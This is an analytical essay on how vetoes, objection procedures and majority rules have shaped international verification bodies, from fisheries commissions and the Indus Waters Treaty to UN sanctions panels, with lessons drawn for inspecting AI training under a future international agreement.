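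At the latest annual meeting, held in Hobart from 19 to 30 October 2026, Argentina and Chile wanted to protect 456,000 square kilometres near the Antarctic Peninsula, where much of the krill fishing takes place. China and Russia blocked the plan again, according to UA.News' *CCAMLR fails to agree on marine protected areas and krill rules*. Heath (2026) notes in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* that it was the tenth year in a row without a new protected area.

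This time China proposed a protected area of its own, in the east of the Southern Ocean. It also proposed to redefine protected areas so that they would be smaller and shorter-lived and could allow fishing. Walters finds in *China’s Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* (2026) that the proposed rules resemble changes Russia has promoted. According to Infobae's *Termina sin acuerdo la reunión en Tasmania para ampliar la protección* (2026), members agreed to keep negotiating before the next meeting, and a former British environment minister who campaigns for the protected areas thinks the deadlock may be starting to break. That may be right, but campaigners have reason to sound hopeful, and China's proposal could also be a way to weaken the other four.

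The voting rule alone can't explain the deadlock, because the members created the Ross Sea area under the same rule in 2016. They took about five years to agree and made concessions, including letting the area expire after 35 years. Relations between the main powers were better then, and China had less invested in krill.

A majority vote would have created more protected areas, but Chinese and Russian vessels might not have stayed out of them, since only their own governments can punish the vessels. Dialogue Earth defends CCAMLR on related grounds, arguing that members fully enforce a measure only if they have agreed to it.

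Studies comparing fisheries bodies don't settle how consensus affects performance. *Failing the High Seas* (Sarika Cullis-Suzuki and Daniel Pauly, 2010) scored 18 of these organisations, which averaged 57% for their rules on paper and 49% for their results. Weak performance was thus common among bodies with various voting rules. The effect of consensus would be very hard to isolate with so few organisations, which manage different fish for different fleets.

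### Opting out of a quota

Many fisheries bodies use an objection procedure instead of a veto. A single member cannot stop the majority from adopting a catch limit, but a member that objects in time is not bound by it.

The weakness of this arrangement became obvious off Newfoundland in 1995. The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization had limited that year's catch of Greenland halibut (turbot) to 27,000 tonnes. In February its members narrowly voted to give Canada 16,300 tonnes and the European Union 3,400, although Spanish and Portuguese crews had been catching most of the fish in international waters. The EU objected in early March and set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes. Canada and the EU together now claimed almost 35,000 tonnes, which exceeded the total limit even without counting anyone else's catch.

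On 9 March, Canadian patrol vessels fired warning shots and seized the Spanish trawler *Estai* about 245 nautical miles off the coast, outside Canadian waters. Canada said the crew had used a net with illegally small mesh and kept undersized fish. Spain called the seizure piracy, sent naval vessels to the area and took Canada to the International Court of Justice, which ruled in 1998 that it had no jurisdiction.

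The EU's objection was lawful under the organisation's rules. No body had the power to review whether it was reasonable, so Canada used force. The dispute did improve monitoring. In the settlement that April, Canada gave up part of its quota, and both sides agreed to put an observer on every vessel and satellite tracking on about a third of them.

The South Pacific Regional Fisheries Management Organisation, whose treaty took effect in 2012, allows members to object to decisions but reviews their objections. A member has 60 days to object, and may do so only if the decision unjustifiably discriminates against it or conflicts with the treaty or other relevant international law. It must also adopt an alternative measure with an equivalent effect. A panel of three then examines the objection and the alternative. If the panel finds the objection unjustified, the member must accept the decision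 or start formal legal proceedings.

The first two panels both reported within months but reached different results. In 2013 Russia objected that it had received no share of the jack mackerel quota. It had been left out partly because other members doubted its past catch figures. The panel agreed that the decision discriminated unjustifiably against Russia, but it found Russia's alternative unsuitable and recommended one that kept the total catch within the limit. In 2018 Ecuador complained that its share was too small, and the panel ruled against it.

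This could work for changes to an AI agreement's technical rules. Suppose most members voted to halve the permitted size of a training run, and one government objected that the new limit would hurt its companies far more than anyone else's. It could propose to keep the old limit but use fewer chips in total, and a panel would judge whether that was an equivalent restriction. This would be harder to judge than fishing limits, because catches can be added up by weight, while computing power spread over many small runs may not produce the same result as one large run. The objection procedure should not cover inspections, since any state with something to hide would object to them.

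### The neutral expert on the Indus

The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 divides six rivers between India and Pakistan. India, which lies upstream, may build hydroelectric dams on the three rivers allocated to Pakistan, but only within design limits, because a large reservoir or low gates could let India hold back water or release it suddenly.

India and Pakistan each appoint one commissioner, usually an engineer, to the Permanent Indus Commission. The two commissioners must meet at least once a year. If either asks to inspect a dam or another site, they must arrange the tour promptly, without a vote. Their governments also exchange measurements of river flow every month.

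Unlike the American–Soviet nuclear treaties, the treaty lets disagreements go beyond the two commissioners. Either side can take a technical question from an agreed list to a neutral expert, who must be a highly qualified engineer. If the governments can't agree on the expert, the World Bank appoints one, so neither can avoid a ruling by rejecting every candidate. Other disputes can go to a seven-member court of arbitration.

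Pakistan used this procedure in January 2005, after years of fruitless talks about India's Baglihar dam. The World Bank appointed a Swiss engineer, Raymond Lafitte, that May. In February 2007 he approved the gates Pakistan had opposed, but told India to lower the top of the dam by 1.5 metres and cut the usable storage by about 13%. Both governments accepted the decision.

Baglihar is probably the best precedent here for settling a technical accusation between rivals. For example, a neutral expert could decide how much computing power a chip cluster can deliver or whether a set of logs is complete. But Lafitte took 21 months, and India kept building while he worked. A secret training run could finish well before an expert reported on it, so an AI agreement would need a much shorter deadline and probably a duty to pause the disputed activity.

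A later dispute showed that the treaty was unclear about who decides which procedure to use. In 2016 Pakistan asked for a court of arbitration on two other dams, and India asked for a neutral expert on the same ones. The World Bank suspended both requests that December and did not appoint the expert and the court until October 2022, so nobody ruled on the dams for almost six years. India refused to take part in the court's proceedings.

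On 23 April 2025, a day after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India announced that it was holding the Indus Waters Treaty "in abeyance" until Pakistan gave up its support for cross-border terrorism. Pakistan denied any involvement in the attack. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and ending it requires a new treaty between the two governments. Pakistan could therefore veto the treaty's termination, but it could not keep India in the Permanent Indus Commission, which had last met in May 2022.

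India stopped routine sharing of river data. In May it flushed silt from two reservoirs on the Chenab, reportedly without telling Pakistan. The court of arbitration ruled in June that India could not unilaterally end the court's proceedings, and in August it interpreted the limits on dam design largely as Pakistan had argued. India rejected both rulings and called the court illegally constituted. The neutral expert continued his work without India. When floods threatened that August, India sent warnings through its embassy in Islamabad instead of through the commission. India had not resumed participating in the treaty by the end of 2025.

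The neutral expert and the court removed India's power to block a ruling, but neither could inspect a dam without India's cooperation.

### Three commissioners from each side

The United States and Canada created the International Joint Commission under a 1909 treaty to deal with rivers and lakes along their border. Each country appoints three of its six commissioners. A decision takes four votes, so it needs the support of at least one commissioner from each country. If the commission splits evenly, each country's commissioners report separately to their own government, and the two governments try to settle the matter.

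Commissioners have very rarely split evenly along national lines, by the usual counts fewer than five times in more than a hundred cases. In the clearest example, they could not agree on how to share the Belly and Waterton rivers, which flow from Montana into Alberta, and sent separate reports in 1955. Commissioners also disagree with colleagues from their own country. In 2013, five of the six signed a report on water levels in the upper Great Lakes, but the American chair declined.

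The commissioners promise to act impartially and are not supposed to take instructions from their governments, whereas the American and Soviet delegates to the nuclear commissions represented theirs. This probably helps, because commissioners can change their minds without reversing national policy. However, the two countries are close allies, and they also choose which questions the commission receives. The treaty lets either government refer a problem, but by long custom they do so together, so in practice each can veto an inquiry before the commissioners vote.

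This custom can hide disagreement, as it did over pollution in the Elk River. Coal mines in British Columbia release selenium, which harms fish, into water that flows into Montana. In 2018 American commissioners complained to the State Department that their Canadian colleagues would not endorse a report containing recent data on the problem. The two governments did not ask the commission to study the pollution until March 2024, more than a decade after Indigenous communities began calling for an inquiry. A low number of split votes is therefore weaker evidence of success than it appears, because some of the hardest questions never came to a vote.

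An AI commission of three Americans and three Chinese could easily copy the voting rule, but few people would expect commissioners to vote against their own government on national security. Separate reports might still be useful because they would show the two governments which facts their experts agreed on, something a deadlocked meeting of diplomats may never establish.

### Mining plans that pass by default

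The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Its Council has 36 members and groups some of them into four chambers for voting. Three chambers have four members each: large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining, and major exporters of the same minerals from mines on land. The developing countries among the other 24 members form the fourth.

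If the Council can't reach consensus on a question of substance, the 1994 agreement lets it pass a decision with two thirds of the votes cast, as long as no chamber has a majority against it. Three votes against are enough to block a decision in a chamber of four. Forethought describes a slightly stricter rule, in which each chamber must supply a majority in favour, but under the agreement abstentions don't block a decision.

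Plans to explore or mine follow a different rule. An expert body, the Legal and Technical Commission, examines each plan first. If it recommends approval, the Council must approve the plan unless two thirds of those voting, including a majority in every chamber, reject it. If the Council doesn't decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan passes automatically. This resembles the red-light rule for chemical weapons inspections, but a plan is even harder to stop than an inspection.

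| If all 36 members vote | Smallest group that can get its way |
|---|---|
| Blocking an ordinary decision of substance | 3, if they form a majority of a small chamber |
| Saving a recommended mining plan from rejection | 2, if they belong to the same small chamber |

Two members can thus get a plan approved against the votes of the other 34. The negotiators wanted to stop the Council from refusing permission for political reasons to companies that had invested heavily in exploration. The Council has approved about thirty exploration contracts and does not appear to have rejected any plan that the experts recommended.

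The rule also gives the expert commission much more power, because without its recommendation a plan needs the ordinary two-thirds majority. Governments nominate the experts, who decide by simple majority, so a government that wants to influence a plan has good reason to start with the commission. An AI body could adopt a similar rule, under which an inspection recommended by the technical staff would go ahead unless every major bloc rejected it, but members would then fight over who appoints the staff.

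Despite default approval, the Council has not settled how commercial mining should be supervised. In 2021 Nauru invoked a clause that gave the Council two years to finish the mining regulations, but they were still unfinished at its July 2025 session. Monitoring of exploration relies largely on the companies' own reports. In April 2025 the Metals Company, a Canadian firm whose subsidiaries hold exploration contracts, applied to the United States for a mining permit. In July the Council asked its experts to investigate whether contractors were meeting their obligations.

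The United States never joined the Authority. The Clinton administration signed the revised agreement, including its voting chambers, in 1994, but the Senate has never approved it. This counts against Forethought's suggestion that the United States stayed out because other members would not accept weighted voting. The voting rule satisfied American negotiators but did not secure American membership, so large concessions to either leading power might not secure its membership in an AI agreement either.

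### Limits of the comparison with security verification

Fisheries and river inspectors usually look at things that governments don't mind showing, such as a trawler's nets and catch or a dam's concrete and gates. Inspectors in a data centre might see military work or the weights of a valuable model, so governments that let foreign officers board their trawlers without a vote may still want a veto over data centre inspections.

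Outsiders can also find evidence without anyone's permission. New Zealand photographed the *Palmer* from the air, and Pakistan can measure its rivers where they cross the border. Blocking a finding therefore does less harm, because other governments already know the main facts and can refuse to buy the fish or take their own measures. But when the facts exist only on a suspect's servers, a veto over inspection can keep everyone else from learning them.

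Delayed decisions also do more harm in AI agreements than in fisheries. Fish stocks usually decline over years, and if a fleet exceeds its catch limit by 1% in one season, the excess can be deducted from the next year's quota. But a developer that completes a forbidden training run has the model and can copy it, whatever a panel decides later.

The United States, China and Russia all belong to the Antarctic commission, as they would to a future AI body. The commission's fishing disputes involve far smaller stakes than advanced AI, yet China and Russia have opposed the other 25 members year after year. Governments would have more reason to use a veto over AI, because they would be protecting their security as well as an industry.

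## When have vetoes stopped verification?

A government can use a veto to block things such as an inspection, a finding or the renewal of the inspectors' mandate. It can also refuse inspectors access without any vote, as North Korea did in 1993. Hostile governments often do both, so people can easily blame a veto for a failure that would have happened under any voting rule.

| Case | Rule | What the dispute or refusal blocked | Inspectors' access |
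|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No veto over punishment (proposed) | The plan itself | None, as no agency existed |
| Test-ban council, 1961 | All three members must agree (proposed) | Progress towards a treaty | None, as no treaty existed |
| Korean truce, from 1953 | A two–two split meant no decision | Joint findings | Limited, and ended in 1956 |
| Vietnam truce, from 1954 | Majority, but unanimity on the gravest violations | Some findings | Tightly limited in the North |
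| Vietnam truce, 1973 | Unanimity | Official reports | Limited and dangerous |
| Chemical attacks in Syria, 2017 | Security Council veto | Renewal of the investigation | Partial |
| North Korea sanctions, 2024 | Security Council veto | Renewal of the monitoring panel | None inside North Korea |

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission for international control of atomic energy. A new authority would own or manage the most dangerous facilities and license and inspect the rest. States that broke the rules would face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. Baruch said he was concerned with the veto "only as it affects this particular problem", according to the text that Evatt relayed to the Australian government in *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*.

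Baruch himself added the clause on punishment. According to a study for the US House of Representatives, available from govinfo, the officials and scientists behind the original American plan unanimously opposed the clause. They saw inspection as a way to get warning. They thought a state that seized an atomic plant would need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat, which would give other states time to go to war with it. Baruch thought the warning might be as short as three months, too little time for a debate in the Security Council.

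The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered that the permanent members had to keep their veto on all questions of peace and security. The United States had wanted that veto too when it helped write the UN Charter, because it would not let others order American forces into action. But Gromyko also objected to inspection itself, calling it irreconcilable with state sovereignty. His counter-proposal, reported in a telegram by Smith (1946), was to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones, which only the United States had.

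The commission's majority went further than Baruch. Its terms, quoted in a parliamentary paper at the National Library of New Zealand, also barred governments from using a veto to obstruct inspection. At the end of December 1946, ten members of the commission approved the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. In June 1948, the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have approved the commission's work.

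Some people at the time thought the veto clause was a mistake. Delegates privately called it "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Bernhard Bechhoefer, a historian of the negotiations whom the House study cites, thought it let Moscow oppose the plan "for the wrong reason", because the argument shifted from the details of control to great-power politics. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that the control agency decide by majority vote "in appropriate cases". The Americans didn't ask which cases those were or pursue the offer.

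Still, the plan would probably have failed even without the clause. The Soviet Union accepted only periodic inspections of declared plants, and its proposals included almost nothing about hidden ones. It was also building its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949. Stalin and Molotov did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable, according to the introduction to *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive. The Americans would not say when they would give up their bombs.

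The clause also gained the United States very little. The ultimate punishment for a great power was war, which a Soviet veto could not have stopped the United States from waging. American negotiators pointed out that the UN Charter already recognised a right of self-defence. They had started a dispute over how to respond to violations, the last decision in the process, before the two sides had agreed to let inspectors in.

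### A three-person council for the test ban

In 1961 the Soviet Union proposed a veto over the daily running of inspections. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating in Geneva to ban nuclear tests, and had agreed that a single impartial administrator would run the control system. On 21 March the Soviet negotiator withdrew his country's agreement to this. He proposed a council of three members, one each for the Soviet Union, the Western powers and the uncommitted countries. The council could act only if all three agreed.

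John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, wrote that the Soviet proposal to put a trio in charge of inspections would nullify independent inspection. His memorandum is reproduced in the U.S. State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation*. The proposal matched a Soviet campaign to replace the UN's single Secretary-General with a similar trio. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, argued that no individual could be neutral between the two blocs. His concern was reasonable, since whoever ran the inspectorate would decide where inspectors went and whom they believed. But the trio would have let the Soviet Union stop any inspection of its own territory.

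The talks faced other obstacles besides the council of three. According to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow offered three on-site inspections in August 1960, while the United States suggested 20. By November 1961 Moscow rejected all on-site inspections as a cover for spies, and in January 1962 it walked out after 353 meetings. McCloy had suspected in April 1961 that the Soviet negotiators wanted to avoid a prompt agreement. In a cable quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, the American delegation complained that the Soviet negotiators were not budging on even the smallest point.

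A test of this explanation came in January 1963, when the Soviet Union again offered three inspections a year. The United States said it needed 10 to 12, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. The two sides were now arguing about a quota instead of a veto, and still couldn't agree. That August they signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. The treaty had no inspections and no commission, because each side could detect most of the banned tests from outside the other's territory.

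The proposed three-person council would have crippled inspections if accepted, but it probably wasn't what prevented them. Negotiators of an AI agreement could face a similar proposal, with one American, one Chinese and one neutral director who must all agree. Neutral directors are usually included to break ties, but this one couldn't do so because every decision would need all three votes.

### The Korean truce

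The negotiators of three Asian truces tried to make supervision impartial by balancing members from each Cold War camp and, in one case, adding a neutral chair.

The Korean armistice of July 1953 created a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission. The UN Command, which had fought for the South, nominated Sweden and Switzerland, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. According to Jonsson's account of its mandate, the commission was to inspect, investigate and report to a military commission of the two sides. It had four members and no way to break a tie, so every decision needed at least one vote from each side's nominees.

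The main job of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission in Korea was to check that neither side brought in reinforcements or new kinds of weapons. Inspection teams were stationed at five ports of entry in the North and five in the South, and could go elsewhere to investigate a reported violation. The Swedes and Swiss complained that the Poles and Czechoslovaks obstructed inquiries in the North. The commission often ended up with two opposing accounts, and under the armistice, a report from some but not all members of an inspection team counted only as information.

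South Korea also wanted the inspectors to leave. In November 1954 a South Korean military police commander warned the Polish and Czechoslovak members to leave the country within a week, according to a speaker in a debate recorded by the United Nations. In June 1956 the UN Command ended the inspections in the South, accusing the communist side of cheating, and the teams in the North left as well. A year later the UN Command announced it would no longer observe the ban on new weapons.

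A fifth member with a casting vote could have ordered more investigations and produced more findings, but it could not have made the North Koreans show their airfields to the teams, or kept the teams in southern ports once the UN Command wanted them out. Both sides also wanted to rearm, so a finding would probably have changed little.

The commission continued to exist for decades after its work ended. North Korea stopped recognising it in the 1990s, and the delegates from its side went home. Stars and Stripes' *DMZ commission marks 3000th meeting* (2007) reports that Swedish, Swiss and Polish delegates still attended the 3,000th meeting, at a table set across the demarcation line.

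### Vietnam after 1954

The 1954 Geneva conference chose Canada from the Western camp, Poland from the communist camp, and neutral India as chair to supervise the ceasefire in Vietnam. Under the ceasefire agreement ("The World and Japan" Database, 1954), the three could adopt most recommendations by majority vote, but they needed unanimity on violations that might restart the war, such as one army entering the other's zone. If they split on such a violation, they had to send the conference's members a majority report and one or more minority reports. A veto could therefore block a formal decision, but the governments that had negotiated the truce would still receive the majority's conclusions.

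The commission could also start an inquiry on its own initiative or at either side's request. But its mobile teams had a right to move freely only along the frontiers, the coast and the demarcation line. Anywhere else, they needed the agreement of the local army command.

The International Commission for Supervision and Control in Vietnam did reasonably well in the first year, when both France and the communist Viet Minh wanted the truce to hold. The historian Brendan Kelly credits it with helping to exchange prisoners and to transfer Hanoi and Haiphong from French to communist administration (in *Supervising a Peace that Never Was*, a collection of Canadian diplomats' recollections; Lansdowne, Etheridge and Calvert, 2023).

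Moving civilians proved harder. The ceasefire gave people 300 days, later extended, to choose which zone to live in. Si Taylor, who served in Hanoi from 1955, recalls that about 750,000 to 850,000 went south. He thinks at least 1.5 million would have gone if the northern authorities hadn't obstructed them. Taylor and his civilian colleagues had no way to check because they could not leave Hanoi without permission, a restriction that did not come from a vote in the commission.

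In 1962, the commission made its most important finding. Canada and India, with Poland dissenting, concluded that North Vietnam had sent armed men and weapons into the South to attack its army and government. They also found that South Vietnam's military arrangements with the United States amounted to an alliance. The majority published these serious findings against both sides, but Kelly sees no effect on the fighting.

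Replacing the veto with a casting vote gave India a great deal of power, and India had interests of its own. In 1963 Canadian and Indian officials finished a legal report on subversion by North Vietnam, but India refused to release it for two years. After the United States began bombing the North in 1965, India sided with Poland on a special report about the raids, and Canada added a minority statement.

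These accounts are mostly Canadian, and a Polish or Indian diplomat would surely describe these events differently. Kelly reports that Canadians had trouble recalling any Polish vote against North Vietnam, whereas Canada voted to censure the South. But he also confirms that Canadian staff passed information to the Americans, so the North had some reason to restrict them.

The Geneva negotiators had planned elections for 1956 to reunite Vietnam. South Vietnam had never signed the ceasefire, and the French command, which had signed it, dissolved itself in the spring of 1956. This left the commission without a legally bound party in the South, although southern officials often cooperated. The negotiators had required unanimity to reduce the commission's activities, which helps explain why it survived until 1973 despite having so little to do.

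### The 1973 commission

When the United States left the war in 1973, the Paris negotiators chose a weaker design. The new commission had four members, with Canada and Indonesia on one side of the Cold War and Hungary and Poland on the other, and it had to act unanimously. Under the protocol reproduced in CVCE's *Agreement on Ending the War and Restoring Peace in Vietnam* (1973), members who disagreed could send separate views to the parties, but these "shall not be considered as reports of the Commission". The 1962 findings could not have counted as an official report under this rule.

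The warring parties' joint military commission made things worse, because it also decided unanimously and referred its disagreements to the four supervisors. A dispute could therefore go from one deadlocked body to another. Any party had the right to request an investigation, but each inspection team had to act as a single body with representatives of all four countries, so a reluctant delegation had many chances to delay.

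According to Kelly, the Poles and Hungarians did everything they could to prevent investigations of North Vietnam. The head of the Canadian delegation, Michel Gauvin, responded by telling the press what the commission would not report, which he called an "open mouth policy". Canada had asked in advance for full freedom of movement and for a lasting political body to receive the reports, and got neither. The Government of Canada's *International Commission for Supervision and Control* confirms that Canada had agreed to serve only on condition that it could leave. It left on 31 July, and Iran replaced it, according to Clemson University.

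*Vietnam Ceasefire Enforcement*, a page by the Canadian charity Valour Canada, reports more than 18,000 ceasefire violations during Canada's six months in Vietnam. A majority rule would have made little difference to this number. The commission had two members from each camp, so a vote along camp lines would still have tied. The armies were also still fighting, and in April 1973 a missile brought down one of the commission's helicopters, killing all nine people aboard.

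The unanimity rule kept the commission from speaking publicly as a body, so Gauvin had to speak for himself. The commission could still help with tasks that both sides wanted done, such as supervising exchanges of prisoners. Turcotte and MacFarlane (2025), in *Between Frustration and Success*, call the mission a partial success because of the help it gave the United States.

The protocol did protect the commission's budget. If the parties could not agree on a new budget, the old one stayed in force and they had to keep paying.

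### The end of the Syria investigation

In Syria, a veto stopped an investigation that was producing results. In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created a joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to identify who had carried out chemical attacks. Other OPCW inspectors were already checking whether attacks had happened, but they had no mandate to assign blame.

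The joint investigators eventually blamed the Syrian government for four attacks and the Islamic State group for two. Russia, Syria's ally, disputed their findings against the government. In February 2017, after the first of those findings, Russia and China vetoed a proposal for sanctions on Syria that had received nine votes for and three against, with three abstentions. The veto blocked the sanctions, but the investigators continued their work.

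Their mandate was due to run out in November 2017. The Council voted on four attempts to extend it:

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstaining | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October | American, one year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November | American, one year | 11 | 2 | 2 | Russian veto |
| 16 November | Russian text, put forward by Bolivia | 4 | 7 | 4 | Too few votes |
| 17 November | Japanese, 30 days | 12 | 2 | 1 | Russian veto |

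The first vote came two days before the investigators blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia said it wanted to read their report before deciding. Afterwards it complained that the investigators had not visited the town and had taken no samples at the airbase from which the aircraft allegedly flew. The complaints had some substance, but the investigators had other evidence, including samples, witnesses and analysis of the sarin. Russia's own draft resolution would have extended the mandate on condition that the investigators redo the work.

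The investigation ended because of the veto, not because access was incomplete. The Syrian government had let the investigators visit the airbase, and they had reached conclusions even though fighting made Khan Shaykhun too dangerous to visit. Without the veto, they would almost certainly have gone on to study later attacks. Instead, when chlorine killed dozens of people in Douma on 7 April 2018, no international body had a mandate to say who was responsible. Three days later, Russia vetoed an American proposal to create one, which twelve Security Council members supported.

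### A majority vote in The Hague

Britain and its allies then took the question to the OPCW's own members, who have no veto. At a special session in The Hague on 27 June 2018, 82 states voted to let the organisation's staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria, and 24 voted against. The decision passed because it needed only two thirds of the votes cast, or 71, while a consensus rule would have let Syria block it alone.

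The new team blamed the Syrian air force for chemical attacks in its first report, in April 2020, and in January 2023 blamed it for the Douma attack as well. The team had the power to reach findings, but Syria refused to deal with it or let it into the country, so it had to rely on interviews, satellite images, earlier samples and material from other governments. It could do so because survivors had left the country and because sarin contains chemical traces that laboratories can compare years later.

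The change also made the organisation less legitimate in the eyes of the states that lost the vote. Its members had usually decided by consensus, and Russia argued that they had no right to give the staff a task that belonged to the Security Council. Russia and Syria rejected the reports. No member left over the decision, and in April 2021 the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. But they could not impose binding sanctions on Syria without the Security Council, where Russia had a veto.

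After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new authorities invited the organisation back, and its experts began visiting sites in March 2025. The voting rule had not changed since 2018, so Syria's earlier refusal explains why the organisation lost access after the workaround. Russia's veto had ended the investigation before the workaround.

### The North Korea panel

On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Thirteen Security Council members voted for renewal and China abstained. The panel's mandate ended on 30 April, after almost fifteen years.

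The panel's eight experts never had the right to inspect anything inside North Korea. They relied on satellite images, shipping records, seized cargoes and information from other governments. Shortly before the panel closed, some of them travelled to Ukraine, examined the debris of a missile that had hit Kharkiv and identified it as North Korean. This finding also implicated Russia, because UN sanctions prohibit buying weapons from North Korea.

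Russia had said it would support the panel if the Council put a time limit on the sanctions themselves, which the other members would not accept. But Russia's arms purchases gave it an obvious reason to want the panel to end. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from some votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions. Russia could therefore veto the renewal of a panel that was investigating Russia's conduct.

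North Korea would have refused inspectors under any voting rule, but the panel had worked despite that refusal since 2009. It stopped working within five weeks of the veto. The sanctions stayed in force because, like the overall Antarctic krill limit, they had no expiry date. Lifting them would have required a new resolution, which the United States could veto. An AI treaty could protect its inspectors in the same way by giving them a permanent mandate.

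### Monitoring outside the UN

In October 2024, eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. Its first report, in May 2025, covered North Korea's military cooperation with Russia, including shipments of artillery shells and missiles. Its second, in October 2025, covered hacking and the North Koreans who take remote IT jobs under false identities.

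No member of the team has an interest in protecting North Korea, so the team can publish what the UN panel might have had to soften. In September 2018, for example, the American ambassador accused Russia of pressing the panel to change a report about Russian violations. But the team's membership also makes its findings easier to dismiss. The UN panel included Russian and Chinese experts, whose participation gave its findings some weight. The team's eleven governments are all American allies or close partners, and North Korea and Russia dismiss it as illegitimate.

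The team also lost the UN backing that the panel had when it asked other states for information. The Security Council had urged every UN member to cooperate with the panel, so its experts could write to a government in Africa or the Gulf and ask about a ship or a bank account. A government outside the team can ignore a letter from the team without ignoring the UN. The team gained no access to North Korea to make up for this loss.

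A group of governments could likewise monitor AI by pooling chip sales records and satellite images without a suspect's permission. But if a veto ended inspections inside data centres, an outside monitoring team would be a weaker replacement than the one for North Korea, because North Korea's missiles and ships leave the country, where others can observe them.

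## Do vetoes protect states from abusive inspection and unilateral action?

The record gives some support to three arguments for a veto, but less than their supporters suggest. Governments that insist on a veto usually say it protects them from spying by inspectors and stops a majority from using the verification body against a minority. Supporters also claim that powerful states would refuse to join without one.

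### Spying through the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Iraq had lost the war and had no veto over inspections. American intelligence services later used the commission for at least two eavesdropping operations.

UNSCOM's leaders knew about one eavesdropping operation and wanted it to pick up the radio messages that Iraqi security forces used to hide weapons from inspectors. *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999) reports that the United States monitored these forces on and off for nearly three years, using equipment that inspectors had secretly installed. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* explains that American officials gave UNSCOM the material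 relevant to its work and kept the rest. The same forces guarded Saddam Hussein, and some press reports claimed that the intercepts helped the United States choose targets when it bombed Iraq in December 1998.

The other operation apparently took place without UNSCOM's knowledge (Gellman 1999, Washington Post). In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending pictures from its cameras at Iraqi weapons sites to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas inside that intercepted messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops, which had little to do with forbidden weapons. The US government told neither Rolf Ekeus nor Richard Butler, UNSCOM's successive chairmen.

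Gellman relied on documents and unnamed officials. Ekeus doubted the story, because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have noticed the antennas. But when Gellman asked American spokesmen, they declined to repeat their government's earlier denials. The account is probably true, though nobody has proved it publicly.

A veto would have been a poor defence against this. Iraq had agreed to the relay stations, so a right to refuse equipment would have helped only if its technicians had found the antennas. A veto over every inspection would have kept the spies out by keeping the inspectors out too. Iraq concealed its biological weapons programme until 1995, according to Amorim (1999), in *Letter Dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, the report of a UN panel on Iraqi disarmament. By the time of that report, UNSCOM had destroyed or otherwise accounted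 for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles. (Fourteen of the panel's twenty members came from UNSCOM and the International Atomic Energy Agency, so they had some interest in a favourable verdict.)

As remedies, the panel recommended putting more inspectors on the UN's own payroll, instead of borrowing experts from governments, and buying monitoring equipment independently. It said governments could give the inspectors intelligence but should get none back. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, by 11 votes to none with four abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq Adopting Resolution 1284 (1999)* (1999).

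These rules give governments less reason to share what they know, because they get nothing in return. An AI body would face the same problem, since American and Chinese intelligence services would be the most likely both to find a hidden data centre and to misuse a visit to one.

A State Department spokesman told Gellman that Iraq set no precedent because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. But voluntary membership makes spying more dangerous for those agreements, since a member that catches inspectors spying can leave. Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that Ekeus, Butler and the UN Secretary-General all worried about the effect on future agreements.

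### The American retreat from "anywhere, anytime"

The United States had similar fears about inspectors on its own territory. In April 1984, Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a draft chemical weapons treaty in Geneva that became known for its "anywhere, anytime" inspections. Governments would have had to open sites they owned or controlled at 24 hours' notice, with no right to refuse. The Soviet Union rejected the idea, as many in Washington had expected.

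In August 1987 the Soviet Union changed its position and accepted mandatory inspections. American officials then had to seriously consider what Soviet inspectors might see in weapons laboratories, intelligence facilities and private companies, and they also worried about the US Constitution's limits on searches. In July 1991 the United States joined Britain, Australia and Japan in proposing more time before inspectors entered a site and more limits on what they could see there.

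The final treaty doesn't let a state refuse a challenge inspection, but it lets the state negotiate what inspectors see inside. Britain had already tested this in practice inspections at its own secret military sites, where officials covered sensitive equipment and let the inspectors pick a few rooms at random. Governments could run similar trials in their own data centres before negotiating an AI agreement, to find out which secrets they can protect without a veto.

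Although the United States gave up a veto in the treaty, Congress wrote one into US law as a safeguard beyond managed access. The 1998 law that put the treaty into effect allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Using that power against a challenge inspection would break the treaty. No president has had to decide whether to do so, because nobody has requested a challenge inspection.

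### Safeguards that don't need a veto

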